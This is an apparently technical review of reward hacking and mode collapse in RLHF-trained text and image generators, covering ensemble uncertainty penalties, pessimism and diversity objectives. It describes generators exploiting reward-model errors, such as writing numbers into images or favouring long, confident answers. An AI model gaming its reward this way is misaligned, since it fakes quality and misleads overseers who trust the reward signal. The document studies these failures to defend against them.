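# Uncertainty estimation and diversity promotion as defences against reward-model exploitation in generative models

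## How a generative model comes to exploit its reward model

Uncertainty estimation and diversity promotion are two ways of protecting a generative model from flaws in the reward model used to train it. A generative model produces text, images or video in response to a prompt. A reward model is a second neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number estimating how much people would like the output. Developers use a reward model because training needs far more judgements than people can supply. They then train the generative model to raise this number, which is only a proxy for what people want. Reward hacking occurs when this proxy reward rises while the true quality of the outputs falls. It often comes with mode collapse, in which the generative model mostly produces one or a few kinds of output.

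Some exploits are easy to see. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on prompts that asked for a given number of animals. LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, described each image, and the reward was higher the closer the description was to the prompt. The generator learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One sample has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. For text, RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens (fragments of words) repeated because they trigger quirks left over from the reward model's training.

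### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People find it easier to choose between two outputs than to write an ideal one, so the training data usually consist of pairs: a prompt x, the output that a rater chose and the output that the rater rejected. The standard statistical account of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every output y a hidden score r(x, y) and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

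P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them, which amounts to minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a "head" that produces a single number, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

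The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and anyone comparing several reward models has to align their scores first. A more serious limitation is that the loss includes only the pairs that raters saw. The score for an output unlike any of those is an extrapolation, and the training procedure does not ensure that it is accurate.

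### Optimising against the score

If the generator simply maximised the score it could wander anywhere the score happened to be high. The usual objective therefore charges it for moving away from a reference model, normally the generator as it stood before reward training:

maximise (average reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the generator in training and π₀ is the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under π to its probability under π₀. The weight β sets the penalty for each nat, the unit of this divergence.

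This problem has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use throughout *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor exponential in its score, then uses Z(x) to rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. Lowering β makes this factor rise more steeply with the score. Real training only approaches this optimum. In tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that three common training algorithms fell well short of the best reward obtainable for a given divergence.

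Best-of-n sampling came much closer, without any training of the generator. The user draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The standard formula for the divergence from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000, so a large n acts roughly like a low β in training.

Many recent generators train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the company DeepSeek, introduced for mathematical reasoning in text. Older methods need an extra network to estimate how much reward a prompt normally earns. GRPO instead draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of output i is

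advantage = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

and training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. The KL penalty goes directly into the loss. Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out: where rewards in a group hardly vary, small differences turn into large advantages.

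A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise over many steps. Black and colleagues treated each step as a decision in which the partly denoised picture is the state, the slightly cleaner one is the action, and the reward arrives after the last step. This helps because the probability of each step can be calculated exactly, as *VGGRPO* (2026) explains for video, while the probability of the finished picture is intractable. Flow-matching models, now the common type, take deterministic steps, so *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to each step in a way that leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. This makes it possible to apply the group-relative advantage to images. *AdaGRPO* (2026) builds on the same combination of group comparison and KL penalty.

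### A worked example

Suppose that for some prompt a generator can produce only three outputs. A and B are good, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.85 on both the proxy and the true scale. E is an exploit: its proxy reward is 1.0 and its true reward is 0. The reference model seldom produces E. Putting these numbers into the formula for the optimum gives:

| | E | A | B | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
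|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 49% | 49% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 6.5% | 58.2% | 35.3% | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 84.8% | 14.0% | 1.1% | 0.98 | 0.14 | 2.96 |

The proxy reward improves at each step down the table, but at β = 0.02 the generator is close to useless. This happens because the reward model wrongly scores E above A, though by only 0.1. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that lead corresponds to raters preferring E 52.5% of the time, whereas the true scores imply about 29%. Optimisation multiplies the odds of E against A by exp(0.1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.02. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the shortfall from optimising the proxy instead of the true reward grows exponentially with the size of the reward error and with 1/β.

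Changing the optimiser does not remove the problem. Best-of-100 sampling returns E whenever at least one of the hundred draws is E, which happens 87% of the time. Under GRPO, a group of eight with one E, four As and three Bs gives advantages of about +2.3 for E, +0.1 for each A and −0.9 for each B. The single E therefore dominates the update, and training makes B less likely even though B is a good output.

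At β = 0.02, most of the generator's outputs are worthless, and they lack variety because one output makes up 85% of them. Either failure can occur without the other. If the reward model is corrected so that E scores 0, and β stays at 0.02, A takes 92% of the probability and B takes 8%. The mean true reward is then 0.90, which is higher than the reference model's, but most of the variety is gone. If the reward model is instead left faulty and E is split into twenty different exploits, each with a reference probability of 0.1%, the optimum gives each exploit about 4%. The outputs then look varied, but the mean true reward is still 0.14.

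So we need to know the true reward to tell whether a generator is exploiting its reward model. A measure of variety is not enough by itself, and neither is the proxy reward, which rises in all of these cases.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

In ordinary use nobody has the true reward, and hiring people to grade enough outputs to trace a smooth curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

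The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it for a while, flattened, and then fell. Training past that peak is overoptimisation, and most later work on the subject takes this pair of curves as its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

- d · (a − b·d) under best-of-n sampling
- d · (a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning

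where a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. Under best-of-n the peak therefore lies at d = a/2b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and only afterwards tried it at n = 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction. Larger proxies had a smaller b, meaning a later and gentler fall. More comparisons helped too, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did barely better than chance. Enlarging the generator from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

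The three-output example reproduces this shape if the exploit is rarer. When E has a reference probability of 0.1%, the mean true reward rises slightly, from 0.874 to 0.877 at β = 0.05, because the generator is mainly learning to prefer A to B. It then falls to 0.70 at β = 0.02 and to 0.02 at β = 0.01.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to outputs that drift outside the reward model's training data, where patterns that held in the data fail. For example, longer answers may be better across the whole training set but stop being better beyond some length. They also show that if the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the proxy would partly favour noise but never lower the gold reward, so the fall must come from a different kind of error. They did not test their explanation directly, but it is the main reason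 to think that uncertainty estimates could help, since a reward model's uncertainty should be high on unfamiliar outputs.

The design's inventors acknowledge that it uses a gold model in place of human raters, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. The gold and proxy models were also both GPT-3-style networks, which may share blind spots that human raters lack.

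Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. The allowed divergence should then grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They checked the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a range over which the square root of log M rises by only 40%. For their smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy show that returns diminish steeply but do not establish the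 exact formula. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the breadth of the prompts grew along with M, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest.

### What the KL penalty protects

The objective already includes one defence, the KL penalty, but the evidence on how well it works conflicts. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved from its starting point. The penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would have done. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty helped in their *Flow-GRPO* experiments, which trained an image generator on GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks the number, colour and position of objects. Without the penalty, GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, while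 the score from DeQA, a separate model that grades image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, accuracy again reached 95% and DeQA fell only to 4.01, but training took longer.

I would not read these as contradictory findings about one quantity.

Gao and colleagues measured the reward that their proxy approximated, whereas Liu and colleagues measured image quality, which the GenEval reward did not cover. Staying near the reference model preserves qualities that the reward leaves out, but it does not correct mistakes in the reward itself.

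Liu and colleagues also trained on PickScore, a reward model fitted to human comparisons of images. Dropping the penalty left the image-quality scores intact, with DeQA at 4.16, but the pictures converged on a single style and different random seeds gave nearly identical results. It is harder to tell whether the images also got worse in ways PickScore misses, since Liu and colleagues suspect that their quality measures overlap with PickScore and so would not detect the same faults. They count the loss of variety as a form of reward hacking, but it should be distinguished from exploiting the reward model's errors because the two defences address different failures.

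### Two defences and two kinds of doubt

An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward of outputs that the reward model has too little evidence about. A common version trains an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The rules for combining their scores vary. In the three-output example, a penalty of 0.2 on E alone cuts its share at β = 0.02 from 85% to about 0.03%, but A's share is then 92%.

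A diversity objective rewards the generator for varied outputs, or selects varied outputs during training or sampling. In the example, it would keep the generator producing B as well as A, and would stop E from becoming the only output. It would do little against twenty different exploits, because they are already varied.

Neither uncertainty estimation nor diversity promotion fixes a wrong objective. Black and colleagues rewarded images for having a large file size after compression, and the generator ended up producing noise. Because file size is measured exactly, every member of an ensemble would have given these images the same score.

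An uncertainty penalty needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data and shrinks as data accumulate. This is different from disagreement among raters, which is large in practice. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%. If 60% of raters prefer one picture to another, the Bradley–Terry difference between the two is 0.41. Ten comparisons estimate this difference with a standard error of about 0.65, too large to tell which picture raters prefer, while ten thousand reduce the error to 0.02. The raters still disagree as much as before, but the reward model's score is now based on enough data. Epistemic uncertainty can also be high where raters would agree. They might unanimously reject an exploit like E, for example, but no one has ever shown it to them.

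Random disagreement slows learning but does not change its general course. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, about a third of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking, but the peak gold reward still followed the same curve, with a slightly looser fit. Lasting differences of taste are harder to handle. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues stresses that feedback varies systematically between annotators. If half of them prefer ornate pictures and half prefer plain ones, a single score will rate the two styles about equally, however many comparisons are collected.

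A predicted preference near 50% is therefore a poor sign of epistemic uncertainty. It can mean that the reward model lacks data, that raters are split, or that the two outputs are about equally good. In the example, the reward model gives A a 51% chance of beating B, and both scores are correct.

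## What theory says about penalising uncertain rewards

The penalty of 0.2 that removed the exploit in the three-output example was arbitrary. A developer needs a rule for turning uncertainty into a penalty, and some reason to expect that the penalty will improve the generator. One line of theory derives the penalty from a game against an imaginary adversary. Another subtracts a statistical margin of error and proves a limit on the resulting loss of true reward.

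### An adversary who pays to change the rewards

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward model's single score with a probability distribution p over the scores an output might deserve. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability. The generator's objective still requires a single number for each output, called the effective reward.

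Suppose that an adversary may replace p with another distribution Q. The adversary wants the average score under Q, written E_Q[r], to be low, but pays β for each nat by which Q diverges from p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

effective reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

Hahami and colleagues solve this with a Lagrange multiplier. A shorter route starts from a guess at the answer:

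Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

This distribution shifts probability from high scores to low ones. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r = −β log C − β log(Q*(r)/p(r))

Putting this expression for r into the adversary's total makes the terms in p cancel:

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log C + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*)

The first term on the right does not depend on Q. The second is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Q*. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and

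effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Finance theorists call this quantity the entropic risk measure. It never exceeds the mean score, and it equals the mean only when p puts all its probability on one score.

Replacing r with the effective reward turns the factor exp(r/β) in the generator's optimum into the harmonic mean of the factors that the ensemble's members would give separately. Averaging the members' scores instead would give the geometric mean. A harmonic mean is small when a sizeable fraction of its terms are close to zero, so a few low-scoring members can make the generator much less likely to produce an output.

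The adversary's β, which measures distrust of the reward model, can differ from the β of the KL penalty, which limits how far the generator moves. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity but allow a multiple of β instead. The formula therefore determines the form of the penalty, but its strength is still a choice.

The derivation also does not specify what p describes. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same identity to losses, with the signs reversed, and interprets it as protection against every distribution within some KL divergence of the original. In that paper, the uncertain quantity is the mix of safe and unsafe prompts that a model will receive after training. The penalty addresses epistemic uncertainty only if p represents what the reward model has not learned, rather than the spread of raters' opinions.

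### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Coste and colleagues had tested three rules for combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the effective reward contains all three. Expanding it in powers of 1/β gives

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where μ is the mean score, σ² the variance and κ₃ the third central moment, which is negative when the scores have a long tail on the low side.

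As β grows, every term after the first vanishes, leaving only the mean. The generator's objective is linear in the reward, so a developer who fully trusted p and cared only about the expected result would use the mean at any β. Hahami and colleagues instead read the mean rule as assuming that uncertainty does not matter, which is a weaker case for it. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the mean is a hedge against p being wrong, or a decision to give up some expected reward to avoid bad outcomes.

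As β shrinks, the adversary can make larger shifts, and Q* concentrates on the lowest score in the ensemble, so the effective reward approaches that score. Taking the minimum suits a developer who thinks the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, and it ignores every other score.

If p is a normal distribution, all terms beyond the second are zero and the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). Coste and colleagues had treated λ as a free parameter, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning it may have compensated for variance estimates that were too large or too small. Fixing λ by formula rules out this compensation, so the estimated variance has to match the reward model's real errors.

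In the three-output example, a penalty of 0.2 on E at β = 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 among the members' scores. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the same disagreement would be only 0.04, and E would still outscore A.

### Ten reward models and a suspect answer

Hahami and colleagues illustrate their formula with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect answer a high score and two a low one. If the high score is 2 and the low score is −1, the suspect answer has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 1.44. A safe alternative that all ten models score at 1 keeps that score under every rule, because the models agree about it.

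| β | Probability the adversary puts on the low score | Exact effective reward of the suspect answer | Variance rule, μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | over 99.99% | −0.68 | −2.20 |

The mean rule selects the suspect answer at every β, and the minimum rule never does. The exact formula switches to the safe answer when β falls below about 2.2, and the variance rule switches when β falls below 1.8. At β = 1, the variance rule penalises the suspect answer too little, because the answer's two low scores are far below the rest and variance does not distinguish low outliers from high ones.

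At β = 0.2 the variance rule is too harsh. It gives the suspect answer a value of −2.2, which is lower than any of the ten scores, so no reweighting of them could produce it. This does no harm when the alternative is the safe answer. But if all ten models gave the alternative a score of −2, the rule would prefer it, even though every model scores the suspect answer higher.

At β = 5, the suspect answer scores 0.24 higher than the safe answer, but this has little effect on the generator because it multiplies the suspect answer's odds against the safe one by only 1.05. At β = 0.2, the suspect answer's lead of 0.4 under the mean rule multiplies those odds by 7.4. The uncertainty penalty is therefore weakest where the KL penalty already keeps the generator close to the reference model.

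With a sample of only ten members, the usual estimator of variance divides by nine instead of ten, which gives 1.6 and lowers the variance rule's result at β = 1 to 0.60. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members and 47% for ten. The exact formula tends to come out too high with few members, and a single low score can dominate it at low β. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, but the example is evidence against using it at a β as low as 0.2.

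All these rules rely on disagreement, so they do not lower the reward of an output that every member overrates equally. Suppose the suspect answer's true score is −1 but all ten members give it 2. The variance is zero, and the mean, the minimum and the exact effective reward are all 2. The adversary cannot introduce the true score either, because any Q that gives probability to a score with zero probability under p has an infinite KL divergence from p.

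### Independent errors and shared ones

Monteiro Paes and colleagues trace how a reward model's errors pass through optimisation. Write e(y) for the proxy reward of output y minus its true reward. Compared with the generator that is optimal for the true reward, the one that is optimal for the proxy multiplies the probability of y by

exp(e(y)/β) / E*[exp(e/β)]

where E* is an average over the outputs of the truly optimal generator. The true reward lost is the negative of the covariance between this factor and the true reward. An error that is equal for all outputs cancels out. Errors do harm when they favour bad outputs over good ones.

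In the three-output example, the error is 1 for E and 0 for A and B. At β = 0.02, this error raises the odds of E against A by a factor of exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, compared with the true reward. The exponential growth that Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe applies to this factor. The loss levels off once exploits have most of the probability. It is 0.76 here and could not exceed 0.9 at any β.

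They also limit how far apart two generators can be in true reward if one is optimal for a reward r and the other for a reward s. The difference is at most

(W/β) · (standard deviation of the true reward) · (root-mean-square difference between r and s)

with both statistics taken over the reference model's outputs. If all scores lie between −B and B, then W is at most exp(2B/β). A sufficiently accurate reward model therefore gives a nearly optimal generator, but the constant is enormous. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, W/β can reach about five billion. Accuracy on the reference model's typical outputs is thus weak reassurance about a generator that training has pushed hard.

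The same inequality yields a theorem about averaged ensembles. The theorem assumes that the n members are independent draws from one distribution of reward models, such as repeated training runs, that all scores are bounded, and that the generator reaches the exact optimum for the members' average score. As n grows, the generator's true reward then approaches that of the generator optimal for the distribution's mean reward, and the bound on the expected gap shrinks as 1/√n. This is because independent errors partly cancel in the average, and the inequality carries this over to the generator.

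Whether this helps depends on how close the mean reward is to the true reward. Training runs that differ only in their random seed can meet the independence condition once the data and the pretrained model are fixed, but they can still share any error that the data or the pretrained model produces. If the average score of E over all possible runs is 1.0, a bigger ensemble makes it more likely that training yields the generator that produces E 85% of the time at β = 0.02. Monteiro Paes and colleagues expect correlated errors in practice because developers often build all the members from the same pretrained model.

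The theorem is about plain averages and gives no reason to subtract disagreement as well. It also requires exact optimisation, which is hard to achieve, given how far their three training algorithms fell short of the optimum.

### When a margin of error gives a guarantee

The case for subtracting a penalty from uncertain rewards starts from the fact that an output can rank first either because it is good or because its estimated reward happens to be too high. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the second effect spurious correlation, because the choice and the errors come from the same data. In offline RL, the learner works from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data.

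Suppose 100 worthless outputs each have a true value of 0 and one human grade, while one good output has a true value of 1 and 100 grades. Each grade has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest grade among the worthless outputs will typically be about 2.5, so ranking by average grade picks a worthless output almost every time.

A lower confidence bound is the estimate minus a margin of error. Here, for all the margins to hold at once with 95% probability, they need to be about 3.5 for an output with one grade and 0.35 for the output with 100 grades. Subtracting them leaves the good output with a score of about 0.65 and the best of the others with about −1.

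*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general proof in a few lines. Let r̂ be the estimate and b the margin, let y* be the best output, and let ŷ be the output with the highest r̂ − b. If every true reward lies within its margin, then

- r(y*) ≤ r̂(y*) + b(y*), because the margin holds for y*
- r̂(y*) + b(y*) = [r̂(y*) − b(y*)] + 2b(y*), by rearrangement
- r̂(y*) − b(y*) ≤ r̂(ŷ) − b(ŷ), because ŷ has the highest lower bound
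- r̂(ŷ) − b(ŷ) ≤ r(ŷ), because the margin holds for ŷ

Together these give r(y*) ≤ r(ŷ) + 2b(y*). The chosen output is worse than the best one by at most twice the best output's margin, which is 0.7 in the example. The other outputs' margins do not appear in the bound, so adding a thousand poorly understood outputs would hardly weaken it.

According to the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the main advantage of pessimism is that guarantees require data about only one good policy, rather than every policy the optimiser might choose. The learner then does nearly as well as that policy, which need not be the best one. Jin and colleagues extend the result to sequences of decisions, where the loss is at most twice the total margin expected along the best policy's path. For a class of linear problems, they also prove that no method can improve much on this bound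 in the worst case.

The proof requires the margins to hold for all outputs at once, so margins that are reliable on typical outputs are not enough. If each margin individually holds with 95% probability, about five in a hundred will fail, and selection favours the outputs whose estimates are too high.

An ensemble's disagreement does not automatically meet this standard. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) gives the same caveat about its own penalty, which it treats as an adjustment to the algorithm that would need an additional calibration result to be read as a valid lower confidence bound. The variance rule is even further from a margin of error, because the size of its penalty depends on β. For the suspect answer, it subtracts 0.6 standard deviations at β = 1 and three at β = 0.2, although the evidence about the answer is the same.

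Reward models learn from comparisons rather than grades, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a similar guarantee for that case in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and output. Their method judges each policy by the least favourable weighting that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. With n comparisons, the loss falls roughly as √(d/n), multiplied by a term that is large when the data cover the best policy poorly. They also construct a problem with four outputs in which maximising the ordinary estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are, while the pessimistic method's loss falls as 1/√n.

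Comparisons measure only differences between outputs, so they cannot determine the weight of a feature that all outputs share. A naive calculation would therefore give unlimited uncertainty for outputs even when the data are sufficient to rank them. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by measuring every output relative to a fixed reference point, such as the most common set of features in the data.

Other gaps in the comparisons are real. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe raters who compare search-tool answers with each other and direct answers with each other, but never compare across the two groups. Adding any constant to the scores of all the search-tool answers then leaves the training loss unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' method would assign a wide margin to any comparison between the groups if the features distinguish them. An ensemble would reveal the gap only if its members happened to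 learn different score offsets between the groups.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to implement their method directly when the reward model is a neural network. They see the usual KL penalty as a rough substitute, because it keeps the generator near outputs that the data cover.

### Whether the KL penalty is enough

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse the two defences together. Their algorithm subtracts a margin of error from each output's average grade and puts the result into the usual formula for the optimum. They assume a finite list of prompts and outputs, true rewards between 0 and 1, and noisy grades for outputs drawn from the reference model. With n grades, the shortfall on the penalised objective shrinks as 1/(βn) when the KL penalty is strong and as 1/√n when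 it is weak. They prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

Their bounds also grow with the number of possible outputs, which is very large for text, so they are useful for showing the trend but not for predicting specific values. The bounds also depend on the largest ratio between an output's probability under the optimal policy and under the reference model. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that some such factor is unavoidable, because near-optimal learning under a KL penalty requires data that cover the optimal policy. It also shows that such data are sufficient.

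*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer does not need the margin of error. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal generator for any such reward gives each output a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its reference probability. Data from the reference model therefore provide some coverage of every generator that could be optimal. The paper's method uses plain estimates and needs a number of comparisons inversely proportional to the permitted shortfall, which matches the best earlier results that relied on pessimism.

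The number of comparisons needed increases by a factor of exp(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. The simulations used β = 1 and six possible outputs, and compared plain estimates with optimistic methods, so they do not test the case in which pessimism should matter.

A large upper bound does not prove that plain estimates fail at low β, since a better proof might lower it. But two other results also suggest that plain estimates are less reliable at low β. In the expansion by Hahami and colleagues, the mean, the exact formula and the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) converge as β rises. Plain estimates fail in the four-output problem of Zhu and colleagues, which has no KL penalty.

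In best-of-n sampling, a large n acts like a low β. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) studies a version that subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each score before choosing. In a simplified linear setting, the paper proves that this version's advantage in true reward over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √log n. It acknowledges that the proof needs strong assumptions about the reward, the generator and the uncertainty estimate.

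### Turning the penalty into a bonus

If an ally replaces the adversary and chooses Q to make E_Q[r] − β · KL(Q ‖ p) as large as possible, the same steps lead to

optimistic effective reward = β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

This value is never below the mean, and its expansion begins μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty now increases it. Hahami and colleagues derive the formula differently. They shift the scores so that the highest possible one is 0, then treat exp(r/β) as the probability that an output counts as optimal. They then average over p and apply Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior. For the suspect answer at β = 1, the optimistic value is 1.79 and the pessimistic value is 0.43.

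During ordinary reward training, this bonus would steer the generator towards the outputs about which the reward model is most uncertain. It becomes useful when the developer can buy true labels. If the suspect answer's true reward is 2, Bradley–Terry raters will prefer it to the safe answer about 73% of the time, compared with about 12% if its true reward is −1. Ten comparisons are usually enough to distinguish the two cases. The developer then has either a better answer or the data needed to correct the reward model. Without new labels, the error remains and the generator keeps training on it.

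Methods that penalise uncertainty are closely related to methods that seek it out. The penalty that Jin and colleagues use is the exploration bonus from earlier work with its sign flipped. Yu and colleagues borrow their uncertainty estimate from "curiosity" methods, which reward a learning agent for reaching situations that a network predicts badly, but they subtract it from the reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest sending raters the pairs whose feature differences are least covered by the existing comparisons. A developer could add the same uncertainty estimate when choosing what raters see next and subtract it when training the generator.

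A strong KL penalty may also make the bonus unnecessary, because it keeps the generator random enough to continue trying different outputs. Wu and colleagues prove that, with plain estimates and a steady supply of labels, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T, again with a factor exponential in 1/β. In their simulations, the shortfall ended slightly higher than with optimistic methods.

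A bonus based on disagreement misses the same errors as the penalty. When all ten ensemble members give the suspect answer a 2, it earns no bonus, and the developer has no particular reason to show it to raters.

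## What theory says about keeping outputs diverse

An uncertainty penalty changes an output's score but not the formula that turns scores into probabilities, and this formula accounts for much of the lost variety. In the three-output example, correcting the exploit's score still left A with 92% of the probability, although B is almost as good. Diversity objectives change either the formula or the reward that goes into it.

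### From reward gaps to probability gaps

In the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, dividing one output's probability by another's cancels the rescaling factor Z and leaves

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this ratio. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.5, then at β = 0.1 the higher-reward one becomes exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a gap of only 0.1 makes it exp(100), or more than 10⁴³, times as likely.

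If the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the reference model's imbalance remains. For example, if a maths problem has two correct solutions with equal reward and the reference model gives one fifteen times as often as the other, the optimal generator does the same at every β. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change the ratio between the two correct solutions. Training on mathematics usually gives every correct answer the same reward, so this case is common.

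When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which output is more common. The two are equally likely when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · (log π₀(y₁) − log π₀(y₂))

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two good regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1.0 but a lower reference probability. The equation predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the more common region in the trained distribution did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The same equation applies when the rare output is an exploit instead of a good output. For E and A, the switch comes at β ≈ 0.031, below which the exploit is more common than the best genuine output.

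GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that mode collapse is often the correct solution to the objective, so better optimisation would not fix it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum. The two results are compatible because that probability can be very small. At β = 0.02, B keeps 1.1% of the probability, which satisfies the proof, but someone who draws ten outputs has only about an 11% chance of seeing B.

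Some developers reverse the KL divergence, averaging over the reference model's outputs instead of the generator's, hoping to cover more kinds of output. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. This formula also preserves the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded outputs. In the three-output example at β = 0.02, reversing the divergence raises B's probability from 1% to 7%, but E's is still 84%.

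### How training amplifies a small lead

The ratio describes a finished optimum, which real training seldom reaches. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path instead. They consider a generator that chooses among a fixed set of outputs and follows the exact gradient of its average reward, with no KL penalty. If pᵢ is the probability of output i and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average, then

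d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The training update to each output is proportional to that output's probability. If two outputs are equally good and a third is worse, the two good ones have the same positive advantage, so the more common one gets a larger update and the gap between them widens.

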